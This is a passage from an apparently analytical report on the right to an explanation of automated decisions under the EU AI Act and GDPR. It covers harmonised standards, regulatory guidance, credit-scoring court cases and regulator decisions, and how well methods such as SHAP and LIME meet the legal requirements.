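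Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments mostly provided more time instead of fixing this. On that view, the Act shouldn't give companies another duty. Testing the explanations of a complex model could be expensive. But stating the purpose in the article would cost almost nothing, since recital 171 already contains it. The records needn't cost much either, because the Act already requires deployers to keep a system's logs, and a bank could store its explanation letter and the model's version number with them.

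## Have standards and official guidance supplied the detail?

Standards and official guidance have so far supplied little of the detail. By early December 2026 the EU had one harmonised standard for the AI Act, and it covers how providers manage quality. The standards on transparency and human oversight are unfinished. Regulators have published useful guidance on explaining decisions, but it doesn't give an applicant or an inspector a way to tell whether an explanation is true.

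### How a request becomes a standard

The Commission first formally asks the European standards bodies to write standards. For the AI Act it asked CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes the drafts. The drafts then go through a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national body, and a formal vote (two of the six steps in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*). The Commission then assesses the finished text against the Act and its own request, and cites it in the Official Journal if it is satisfied.

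The presumption of conformity begins only once a standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal. If the company that supplies a bank's scoring model follows a cited standard on transparency, the authorities must presume that the model meets the parts of Article 13 that the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise. Without a standard, the company would have to guess what "sufficiently transparent" means. Many providers will therefore probably treat the standard as binding, even though it is voluntary.

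Each standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the Act and lists anything relevant that the standard leaves out. The presumption of conformity applies only to what the standard covers. For example, a transparency standard could create a presumption about the instructions for use but not about whether a bank can interpret the scores.

### What the Commission asked for

The European Commission sent its first request for standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and replaced it two years later. The replacement, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten areas for standards. Its specific instructions on transparency are two sentences long. The standards must set specifications for transparency and information to deployers, and these must "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 13. The instructions on human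 oversight are the same, with Article 14 in place of Article 13.

This leaves the drafters to fill the gaps in Article 13. A standard could cover every element of the article and still not specify how accurate an explanation must be.

The Commission was more demanding about the accuracy of AI systems than about the accuracy of explanations, for which it set no similar requirements. The standards on system accuracy must require providers to choose accuracy metrics, declare them and measure them reliably. Where justified, the standards must also set out suitable metrics for particular kinds of system.

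Some of the request's general instructions could help supply the detail. All the standards must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria", but only "where applicable". They must also reflect the state of the art, which the request defines as accepted good practice and not necessarily the latest experimental research. A drafter could use this definition to leave out faithfulness tests, since researchers still disagree about them.

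The request allows standards for particular sectors, where more detail would be easier to agree on. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), a paper on open questions about Articles 13 and 15, calls the Act's broad scope a central challenge because high-risk systems differ widely in technique and use. A standard for credit scoring alone could, for example, specify a reference group. The request refers to specific requirements in section 2.5 for sectoral standards on human oversight, but that section contains only the two general sentences.

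The Commission did not request specifications for Article 86, but it did tell drafters to take the relevant provisions of Chapter IX, which includes Article 86, into account throughout their work. A consumer group on the committee could use this to argue that a transparency standard must equip banks to answer refused applicants. The support for that argument is modest, since the Commission's request doesn't specify which provisions of Chapter IX are relevant.

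### One standard so far

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, in April 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission adopted the new request that June with a deadline of 31 August, about ten weeks later, and CEN and CENELEC missed that too. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that it had cited EN 18286:2026, the standard on quality management under Article 17, in the Official Journal (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). Article 17 requires providers to have procedures for matters such as design, testing, record-keeping and staff responsibilities. A software company with good procedures may well produce better explanations, but Article 17 doesn't specify what the explanations should contain.

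According to European Parliament Research, all the other standards were still in development in October, and no second citation seems to have followed by early December. The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission may need to extend or replace it again.

### What the drafts on transparency and oversight cover

The draft prEN 18229-1 originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight. The Serbian standards institute (ISS) still lists that scope on its page *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*. JTC 21 has since split up the subjects, and CEN's *prEN 18229-1* now covers only logging. It went to enquiry in May 2026. An inspector would need such logs to check a past refusal.

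Transparency now has its own draft standard. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists it as Part 2 of the series, though a project page from the German standards body DIN lists Part 2 as accuracy and robustness. The StandICT.eu listing describes the draft as covering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for transparency in any sector, but doesn't mention explanations or tests of them.

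More is public about the draft on human oversight. The German enquiry on it ran until 7 October 2026, and DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives the draft's contents list. One clause, about a page long, deals with interpreting outputs and with interpretation tools. It covers support and training material for "designated persons", the people who oversee the system, such as a bank's loan officers. Another clause deals with testing for automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. No heading refers to testing whether an interpretation tool describes the model correctly. This gap is odd because a convincing but false explanation could make a loan officer trust a score too much.

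These drafts mainly address organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service, whereas Article 86 binds deployers. A bank that builds its own model falls into both groups, but a bank that buys one is normally only a deployer. The European Commission's method of review makes this mismatch harder to fix. In its February 2026 reply to the EU's Ombudsman, the Commission said it uses a checklist under which requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. Such a standard could require a scoring model to display each factor's share of the score, but it would be poorly suited to specifying what a bank must write in its letter to the applicant.

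The same checklist requires a standard to leave no room for arbitrary choices and its tests to be reproducible. If the European Commission applies this strictly, a clause that only calls for "meaningful" explanations should fail. But drafters can meet the requirement by asking for a chapter on interpretation in the instructions for use, since an inspector can reproducibly test whether the chapter is there much more easily than whether it is right. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found that the level of detail of the technical requirements was one of the main problems.

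### The international standards

Other standards bodies have finished more work on the subject, but none of the documents in the table creates a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

| Document | What it contains | Does it test the quality of explanations? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ISO/IEC 12792 (2025) | Kinds of information to disclose about a system, its context, its models and its data | No |
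| ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) | Approaches and methods for explaining systems, and the aims each one suits | No, it offers guidance on choosing a method |
| IEEE 7001 (2021) | Levels of transparency for users, bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers | Partly, through levels that an assessor can check |
| IEEE P2976 (draft project) | Requirements for calling a method or system partly or fully explainable | Perhaps, depending on the final requirements |

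ISO/IEC 12792, the transparency taxonomy, is a European standard but not a harmonised one. CEN approved it unchanged in August 2025 and published it that November as *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025), but the Commission has not cited it. The taxonomy's headings include the algorithm a model uses, the features it extracts from its input and the source of its data. A software company could fill in every heading without explaining a single refusal. The introduction describes the taxonomy as a basis for more specific standards.

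ISO/IEC TS 6254 deals with explanation methods more directly. It is a technical specification, which ISO often publishes when a field is too unsettled for a full standard. A developer can use it to learn which methods might suit a loan applicant and which might suit an engineer, but it doesn't specify how faithful the explanation has to be.

IEEE 7001 comes closest to a test. For users, a low level of transparency requires only documentation. At a higher level, the user must be able to ask the system why it has just done something, and above that, what it would do in a different situation, which resembles a counterfactual explanation. An assessor can confirm that both functions exist, and the standard's definition of transparency also requires the information to be honest. But the levels rank the kinds of explanation available, and don't include a measure of how closely an explanation matches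 the system's calculation. If a scoring model's explanations falsely cited income for every refusal, they would fail the definition, yet an assessor might need a separate test to notice.

P2976 is meant to define when a system should count as explainable. Even a good definition might not protect an individual applicant, because a method that usually gives correct explanations can still give that applicant a wrong one.

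### Data protection guidance

The most influential EU guidance is older than all of these standards. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities, completed its guidelines on automated decisions in February 2018. The European Data Protection Board, which replaced the group that May, endorsed them.

The Working Party advised controllers to find simple ways of telling people the reasons for a decision or the criteria behind it. Controllers do not have to disclose the whole algorithm, but the information must be complete enough for the person to understand the reasons, and a system's complexity is no excuse for failing to provide it. In one example, a lender explains a credit score by describing the main characteristics it considered, where the information came from and why it was relevant. The information might include the application form, the person's past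 conduct as a customer and public records of insolvency.

That is clearer than the GDPR's "meaningful information about the logic involved". But the refused applicant in the earlier example would learn only that the bank considered past account conduct, and perhaps not that one missed payment had lowered the score by 10 points. For access requests under Article 15, the Working Party expected general information about the factors and their weight "on an aggregate level", and did not think controllers had to explain a particular decision. Aggregate weights can mislead an individual applicant, as in Górski's credit example. The Court of Justice drew on the guidelines but went further in 2025, requiring an account of the individual result.

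The Working Party also recommended testing algorithms and having outside auditors examine systems that make high-impact decisions. Those recommendations concern whether the system works as intended. A lender could follow them all and have a fair and accurate model, but still give applicants the wrong reasons because its explanation tool was faulty.

The UK produced the most practical guidance. In 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute, published *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*. It describes six kinds of explanation:

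- rationale, or the reasons for the decision
- responsibility, or who developed and manages the system and whom to ask for a review
- data, or what information went into the decision and how
- fairness, or the steps taken to avoid bias
- safety and performance, or how accurate and reliable the system is
- impact, or the effects that the system may have on people and society

The ICO and the Turing Institute also distinguish explanations of how an organisation designed and ran its system from explanations of a particular outcome. For a loan applicant, the first might describe how the bank tested its model for bias, and the second how the bank treated the applicant compared with similar people. The guidance advises organisations to choose which kinds to put first according to the setting and what is at stake. It also advises them to prefer interpretable models where these are adequate, and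 to use a black box only after considering the risks and making sure that extra tools can explain it well enough. It reviews the main tools, including LIME and SHAP, and their weaknesses.

A bank that followed this guidance would probably give much better explanations than one that only read the GDPR. But an inspector would struggle to fail a bank that followed it badly, because it sets no minimum standard. The guidance is also not a statutory code, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law.

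The future of the guidance is also uncertain, because the ICO placed it under review after the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act became law in June 2025. The Act permits more solely automated decisions than before, as long as organisations give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. It again leaves largely open what that information must contain, so the ICO has more reason than before to be specific.

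### Guidance on the AI Act

The Commission could have used guidelines to make up for the missing standards. In December 2025 it told national officials, in slides hosted by the Council of the EU, that it would prepare transitional guidelines where standards were most delayed.

The European Commission published guidelines on transparency in 2026. CADE's *European Commission publishes guidance on AI Act transparency requirements* describes them as covering chatbots, generated text, deepfakes and other synthetic content, where the duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. These guidelines don't help a bank work out how to explain a refusal, and the Commission's draft guidelines on classification only help it decide whether its system is high-risk.

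The *Transparency guideline* from Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA) is more relevant to explanations. It covers the Act's transparency requirements in two parts, one on a system's design and one on its instructions for use. This structure follows Article 13, so the guide is mainly useful to providers.

The European Data Protection Board and the Commission announced in 2025 that they were preparing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together. These would be a good place to explain which refused applicants should use Article 86 of the AI Act and which should use Article 15 of the GDPR. They could also set out a calculation that an examiner can check, as the US comments on Regulation B do.

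### Should private bodies decide this?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in EU politics, thinks private bodies shouldn't write such rules in private. It told the Commission that harmonised standards had mostly dealt with product safety, and that the AI Act was the first law to use them explicitly for fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) replied that CEN and CENELEC were private bodies and that it was "not responsible for the content they produce", though it could decide whether to endorse the standards.

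The group complained to the Ombudsman that July. It argued that the Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, and that the public should therefore know who writes them. JTC 21 does not publish its minutes or its members' affiliations, and the group claimed that big technology companies dominate the committee.

In reply, the European Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, it reviews every standard before citing it, and Parliament or a member state can object afterwards. It defended industry's large role by arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical expertise. It also cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts.

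That last figure is hard to check, because the results are on an internal platform and the Commission holds no official statistics. A count of experts also doesn't show who has time to write drafts. The EU does pay some groups to take part, including about €1.37 million a year for the consumer body ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation, but the money covers standards of every kind. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the cost and length of the process.

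In a decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration by the Commission and was satisfied that the standards undergo meaningful review. But she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and suggested how to do so.

This reasonably answers the complaint about procedure, but the Commission's review is a poor safeguard for explanations in particular. The Commission checks whether a standard fulfils the law, and says it may not interfere with the technical content of one that does. For explanations, the law gives it very little to check against. If JTC 21 let software companies choose any reference group, or did not require explanations to be faithful, the Commission would struggle to show that this contradicted Article 13. The experts' choice would then stand, even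 though it affects what refused applicants can find out.

It would be better for engineers to decide how to measure whether an explanation matches a model, and for a public body to decide how close the match must be. The Act already partly allows this. Under Article 41, the European Commission can write and issue its own common specifications, which also create a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use this power, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

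## What happened when people used their right to an explanation?

People who asked companies to explain automated decisions mostly got very little information, and those who went to court to get more often waited years. Their cases established that the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, and regulators have begun to reject the least informative answers. But the courts have not set a test for whether an explanation is true. In the leading case, the customer had reason to doubt the company's explanation only because it made her look like an excellent credit risk.

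All of these cases rely on the GDPR, since Article 86 of the AI Act has no practical effect yet.

### The dispute over whether the right exists

In 2017 the Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of a particular decision. They relied partly on its drafting history. Parliament had wanted to list an explanation among the safeguards in the article on automated decisions, but the final text mentions one only in recital 71.

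The researchers also based their argument on timing. A company can explain a particular decision only after making it, but Articles 13 and 14 apply earlier. Because Article 15 repeats their wording, the researchers argued that it too requires only a general description of the system.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied later that year. They thought that a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" was a right to an explanation, whatever it was called, and that information is meaningful only if people can use it, for instance to contest a decision. They also doubted that explaining the system can be separated so neatly from explaining the decision. If a bank fully describes a formula that always gives the same output for the same input, applicants can enter their own numbers and see why the bank refused them.

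That works for the short scoring formulas in the earlier examples, but not if the bank discloses only that it considers payment history and income. A general description explains a particular refusal only when it is nearly complete, and companies tend to treat a complete one as a trade secret.

Wachter and colleagues probably had the better argument on the drafting history, but the Court of Justice later gave more weight to the purpose of the right, which brought it much closer to Selbst and Powles. But in 2025 the Court also took up an idea from the other side, knowingly or not, when it suggested that a counterfactual might be enough. Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, had proposed counterfactuals as a way to explain a decision without revealing the model's inner workings.

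### Who has to answer?

A more basic problem was that each company could refer the customer to another. The privacy group noyb describes an Austrian electricity supplier that rejected a customer, citing a low score from the credit agency CRIF as its only reason. When the customer asked CRIF, it replied that it had not assessed the customer's credit and that the supplier alone decided on contracts. A diagram in Blasek's (2025) conference slides on German credit scoring shows the same problem, with a customer who is refused a loan because of a score and receives only general information about how scores are made.

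In December 2023, the Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decisions, since it only supplied information to banks.

The Court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with the person. Otherwise, nobody would owe an explanation of the score, because the agency would not count as the decision-maker and the bank usually can't explain a calculation it bought from someone else.

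### The €10 phone contract

The Court considered what an explanation must contain in the case of the Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the credit agency, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, to explain its assessment. The agency appealed, citing trade secrecy. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken the GDPR.

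According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a credit agency had told a woman that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This explanation was close to useless because, even if her age and address counted equally, she couldn't tell whether either had helped or harmed her, or by how much.

The 2019 decision was final, but the agency sent her nothing more. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce the decision, and the city refused because it thought the agency had already told her enough. She then appealed to the city's administrative court, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022). Under Austrian law, an enforcement order must leave no doubt about what the company has to do, and the court would also have to set a penalty for each day of delay. The words "meaningful information" were too vague for such an order, so the judges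 appointed a university professor to tell them what a company would have to hand over.

The professor's full report went further than the minimum list described earlier. For each factor, the agency would have to give the lowest and highest possible values and the nearest points at which the woman's value would change. For example, if people under 30 got 3 points for age and older people got 5, a 29-year-old would see how close she was to a better score. The formula would also have to produce the woman's real score when she entered her own values.

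A company could still invent a formula that happened to give the right total for one person. To guard against this, the professor wanted the agency to list at least 100 other people it had scored the same way and document how it had calculated each score. Alternatively, the court could pick a sample of at least 25. The agency would have to explain any result the formula didn't predict, and if doubts remained, an expert would get access to its computer systems.

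The agency's information gave the woman a particularly high credit rating, yet the phone company had refused her a €10-a-month contract because of the agency's assessment. The Vienna court thought it highly probable that the information was false. It asked the Court of Justice whether information is "meaningful" only if the person can check whether it is true.

### What did the Court settle?

The Court answered in February 2025 that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and of its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. Providing only a formula or describing every step does not meet this requirement.

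The Court thought a counterfactual might be enough, and one could reveal a lot. The professor's examples of the data behind the score included the woman's date of birth, address and sex. If she learned that a man with otherwise identical data would have got the contract, she would have strong grounds for a discrimination claim. But the Court left the choice of counterfactual open, so the agency could tell her only about her address.

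Although the Court did not adopt the professor's list, it did not forbid national courts from ordering something similar, as long as the person also gets an explanation they can understand.

The Court was more cautious about verification than its adviser, Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024). Before the judgment, he had proposed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the information must let people check its accuracy and confirm an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. He also thought that companies need not disclose their algorithms to the person. These positions are hard to combine, since it's difficult to confirm that a method led to a score without being able to calculate the score. He accepted that the disclosed information might be insufficient for this, in which case an authority or court might have to examine more.

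The Court adopted the Advocate General's phrase about a genuine right but not his requirement that people be able to verify the explanation. It merged the Vienna court's question about accuracy with two others and did not mention verification in its combined answer. It noted, however, that people can check their personal data through the ordinary right of access. It also required the agency to explain why the favourable result it had reported differed from the "actual" profile, if the Vienna court confirmed that there was one.

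As a result, people have a clear right to check the inputs to a decision, but it is unclear whether they have a right to the information they would need to check its reasoning. For example, someone who is told they were refused because of a missed payment can check the payment record, but can't tell whether their postcode was the real reason.

The words "actually applied" already make a false explanation unlawful, and a data protection authority can demand whatever it needs to investigate. But someone has to suspect that the explanation is false first. If the agency had sent the woman a false explanation that fitted a bad score, it would probably not have been caught.

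The case then went back to the court in Vienna. No final decision seems to have been published, so it is unclear whether the woman got her explanation.

### Who decides what is a trade secret?

Austrian law had generally let companies refuse access when it would endanger a trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled this out because a member state can't decide in advance how to balance a person's right of access against a company's trade secrets. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much of it the person may see.

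This makes it much harder to defend a 2014 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which applied a law that predated the GDPR. According to Blasek's summary, the ruling allowed SCHUFA to withhold its formula, its weights and even how it formed comparison groups. German borrowers therefore couldn't insist on knowing whom the agency had compared them with, although the choice of comparison group can change the main reason for a refusal.

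The Vienna court had foreseen a drawback of the new procedure. If only a judge sees the formula, the customer can't point out what is wrong with it, and the judge may not notice. The procedure is still a clear improvement on letting the company decide what to keep secret.

PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025) reports a separate case in which the Federal Administrative Court rejected a credit agency's plea of trade secrecy in May 2025. The agency had never submitted the supposedly secret material, despite repeated requests. It was apparently the same agency as in the other case, since both went through a merger on the same day in 2021. The agency had also claimed to have no specific scores for the customer, but the proceedings revealed that it had sent two to other companies, both meaning "very good creditworthiness".

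### The first regulators' decisions

Two weeks after the Court's judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for credit agencies. It warned that a general description of scoring would probably no longer be enough, that an answer must address the individual case, and that it could fine companies that did not comply.

In September 2025, the authority applied this standard to the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. A man had applied to the supplier through an online service that arranges contracts. Within a minute, he received one email welcoming him as a customer and another rejecting him because of his credit rating. He asked both companies to explain. The agency sent him a list of variables that could each have a positive, negative or neutral effect on his score.

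The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) found that this explained nothing, because no other effect is conceivable. The agency had also told the man which way a few of the variables worked, for example that unpaid debts lower a score and owning property raises it, but the Datenschutzbehörde considered this obvious to anyone. The man still couldn't tell whether his data were right or how different data would have changed the result, so he couldn't argue his case.

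The authority gave both companies four weeks to send a proper explanation, though a timely appeal would suspend the order. The explanation had to disclose the specific data and the mathematical and statistical principles behind the score, show how much each input mattered and in what way, describe what the score could mean for a contract, and be understandable to an average person.

| | Expert in the Vienna case | Richard de la Tour | Court of Justice of the European Union | Datenschutzbehörde |
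| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which of the person's data the company used | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| How much each factor counted | Required, with values and thresholds | Required | Not expressly required; a counterfactual may be enough | Required |
| The formula | Required | Not required | Not enough on its own | Only its principles |
| Other people's scores | At least 25, fully documented | Anonymised examples could help | An authority or court decides what to disclose | Not mentioned |
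| A way to check that the explanation is true | Required | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The authority's list is more specific than the Court's judgment, and an agency could hardly satisfy it with another list of variables. But an agency could appear to comply by sending a table of influences that its model never used, and the man would be no better able to detect this than before.

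The agency's lack of a contract with the man was a bigger problem than its poor explanation. The GDPR allows automated decisions that are needed to conclude a contract, and the authority accepted that the supplier, which received up to 10,000 applications a month, needed automated credit checks for this purpose. The agency couldn't rely on that exception because it never intended to have a contract with him, so the authority banned it from scoring him for automated decisions unless he consented.

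During the dispute, the agency read a line in one of the man's letters as a request to correct his data, so it reviewed his score by hand and improved it. This happened long before he received an explanation. By then the supplier had offered him a different tariff, but he had already signed a more expensive contract elsewhere.

### Can a person prove that a score mattered?

Austria's highest administrative court has since made the right harder to use (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). In June 2026 it considered the case of a man who had asked a credit agency for an explanation in 2021. A mail-order company had looked up his score two years earlier. The lower court had ordered the agency to explain because such companies could automatically refuse to let customers with low scores pay later.

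The highest court overturned this ruling because it relied on what "could" happen. The lower court should have established that someone had made a particular decision about the man, that the score had largely determined that decision, and that the decision had significantly affected him. It was not enough that companies paid for these scores and generally gave them great weight.

On this reading, people who haven't yet applied for a loan can't use the right to an explanation to find out how an agency scores them. Even after a refusal, they may struggle to show that the score was the reason, since only the lender knows how it made the decision.

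A German court has been more helpful on that last point. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), LG Bayreuth, a regional court, presumed that a company which pays for a score relies heavily on it, unless someone proves otherwise. A person refused by a lender therefore doesn't have to prove how much the lender relied on the score. This seems fair, because an agency can ask its own clients how they use its scores. The presumption doesn't help people who can't point to any decision.

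Other German decisions had financial consequences. IamExpat's *Consumers can't be denied contracts based on auto SCHUFA score, court rules* reports that a court in Bremen awarded €1,000 to a man whose automated score had kept him from renting a home and getting insurance. In 2025 the Hamburg data protection authority fined a finance company €492,000 for automatically rejecting credit card applications from people with good credit and then failing to explain the rejections properly.

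There is also still disagreement about what an answer must contain to be sufficient. In an earlier Austrian case, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2025) noted that a company had added to its original answer and considered the matter closed, while the authority maintained that even the longer answer was incomplete. *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reports on another set of questions to the Court of Justice about automated scoring.

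### Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola won broader disclosure before any of these credit cases ended. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers from the UK and Portugal. Some asked why Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud, and others asked how the companies allocated rides, set pay and rated drivers.

Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the account closures, so the rules on solely automated decisions did not apply. The court found little evidence that this review had been more than symbolic. It also treated several everyday processes as automated decisions with significant effects, including Uber's system for matching drivers with passengers and Ola's fraud scores. The companies had to explain the main factors and their role in the decisions, and the court rejected their trade secrecy arguments.

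The drivers had some advantages over a refused borrower. An account closure is plainly a decision, and it harms someone who earns a living from the account. Worker Info Exchange, a group that helps gig workers obtain their data, also supported them. Even so, they had to go back to court. The group reports that in October 2023 a judge ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties because it still hadn't properly explained its decisions to two of the drivers.

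As in the credit cases, the ruling gave the drivers better explanations but no way to test them. If Uber told a driver that an unusual pattern of cancelled trips had triggered its fraud system, the driver could dispute the trips but could not check whether they had triggered it.

### What do ordinary requests produce?

Few people sue over a disappointing reply, so court cases are a poor guide to what most people receive. The best evidence on ordinary requests comes from Jacob Dexe, a Swedish researcher, and his colleagues, who studied insurance.

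In a first study, published in 2020, customers asked seven insurers how they set premiums for home insurance. Together these companies had at least 90% of the Swedish market. Some sent examples, some sent lists of factors, and some described the logic of their pricing. At least three probably took longer to respond than the GDPR allows.

In a larger study published in 2022, volunteers sent requests to 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden. The researchers again found shortcomings and omissions in the answers. One possible cause was that the GDPR's language versions differ, which could lead insurers to interpret the duty differently. For instance, where the English text has "meaningful", the Dutch has a word for "useful" and the Polish has one for "important". The Court of Justice later discussed these differences and decided that the meanings complement each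 other, so an insurer can no longer safely pick the least demanding one.

The samples in these studies were small. The researchers had no access to the insurers' models, so they could judge whether an answer was informative but not whether it was true. The insurers may also have owed people less explanation than a credit agency would, because it is debatable whether the price of home insurance affects someone as significantly as the refusal of a loan.

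No comparable study seems to have appeared since the 2025 judgment. The case files are the best newer evidence, and they show how long people waited. The GDPR normally gives a company one month to answer a request. The man the energy supplier rejected waited 20 months between his request to KSV1870 and the authority's decision. The customer in the Federal Administrative Court's case waited more than six years between complaint and ruling. The man who made his request in 2021 learned after five years that the courts would have to reconsider whether he had a right to an answer.

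In 2017 the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale warned that a right to an explanation was probably not the remedy people needed, partly because most people lack the time and expertise to use such rights. The cases so far support them. The man in the KSV1870 case was represented by noyb, and without that help he might well have given up after learning that each variable could be positive, negative or neutral.

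### BEUC's plan for Article 86

To avoid some of these problems, the consumer federation BEUC wants official guidelines that encourage companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, according to its January 2026 paper on Article 86. This would help people who don't know they can ask. It would also give people an explanation while they can still act on it, before they have signed a more expensive contract elsewhere.

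BEUC also proposes that people first ask the deployer for an explanation and then, if the explanation suggests a breach of the AI Act, complain to a market surveillance authority. In support, it cites another Court of Justice judgment, *Ligue des droits humains*, in which the Court held that people need enough information to decide whether going to court is worthwhile. If guidelines prove too weak, BEUC wants the legislature to consider clarifying the law.

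The two steps make sense if the explanation is honest and arrives quickly, but in the Austrian cases people spent years fighting over the first step. The process also works only if the explanation reveals the breach. A company that has broken the rules has a reason to send an explanation that doesn't show it, and BEUC proposes no test of whether explanations are true.

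## Can current explanation methods meet the requirements?

A company that wants to explain its decisions honestly may still fail, because the software that explains a complex model can be wrong. Current methods give exact answers for simple models but only estimates of uncertain quality for complex ones. A language model's own account of a decision often leaves out something that affected the decision.

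### Ten methods scored against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, compared ten post-hoc methods with the Act's explanation duties. One of the three, a legal expert, first worked out which properties each article requires. For Article 86 these were faithfulness, stability, some resistance to manipulation, and sparsity (naming only a few factors). This list is an interpretation based on the article's purpose, since its text doesn't mention these properties.

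The three then used the research literature to score each method on seven properties, from 1 (not exhibited) to 5 (fully exhibited). They split faithfulness into parts. An explanation has no false positives if every factor it names influenced the result, and no false negatives if it names every factor that did.

To get a total for each article, they sort the properties into groups (faithfulness, robustness and complexity), take a weighted average within each group, and then average the groups. A mandatory property has a weight of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. For SHAP under Article 86, with each score divided by 5, this gives:

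- Faithfulness: (1 + 1) / 2 = 1
- Robustness: (1 × 0.8 for stability + 0.5 × 0.8 for resistance to manipulation) / 1.5 = 0.8
- Complexity: 0.6 for sparsity
- Total: (1 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8

The table shows six of the ten methods. The paper gives totals for the top three, and the others follow from the formula.

| Method | What it produces | No false positives | No false negatives | Stability | Resistance to manipulation | Sparsity | Article 86 total |
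| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SHAP | A share of the score for each input | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short rule that nearly always gives the same result | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | A set of rules chosen with the help of SHAP | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| CEM | What had to be present and absent for the result | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | Several counterfactuals | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
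| LIME | Weights from a simple local model | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

SHAP also scores highest for Articles 13 and 14, at 0.84. RuleSHAP is second at 0.70, and partial dependence plots, which chart the average effect of one input, are third at 0.65.

Anchors ranks second for Article 86 despite having the lowest possible score for stability, which the three consider mandatory. The formula averages the scores, so a high score for short explanations can offset a low one for stability. A court would be unlikely to accept that trade-off from a bank. Requiring a stability score of at least 3 would exclude Anchors, CEM, DiCE and LIME.

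The scores are expert judgments. ChatGPT drafted them, and the three then revised every one. They note that the scores only have meaning relative to the other methods in the comparison, and that a high total does not prove compliance. In their test, changing the legal weights by up to 0.2 left the rankings intact, but the test did not vary the 1 to 5 scores, which are probably the weaker part.

### How SHAP divides up a score

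If a model just adds up points, SHAP requires only the subtraction shown in the earlier examples. Problems start when inputs interact, meaning the effect of one depends on another.

Suppose two banks give applicants risk points and refuse anyone with more than 50. Bank A adds 60 points for a missed payment and 60 for a low income. Bank B gives everyone 40 points and adds another 80 only to applicants with both problems. Half of all applicants have missed a payment, half have a low income, and the two are unrelated. Someone with both problems gets 120 points at either bank.

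To explain this score, SHAP calculates the average score of all applicants and then reveals this applicant's inputs one at a time.

| Inputs revealed | Average score at Bank A | Average score at Bank B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60 | 60 |
| Missed payment | 90 | 80 |
| Low income | 90 | 80 |
| Both | 120 | 120 |

At Bank B, the missed payment adds 20 points if SHAP reveals it first (from 60 to 80) and 40 if SHAP reveals it second (from 80 to 120). SHAP takes the average, 30. At Bank A, the missed payment adds 30 in either order. SHAP also assigns 30 points to low income at both banks, so the two explanations are identical.

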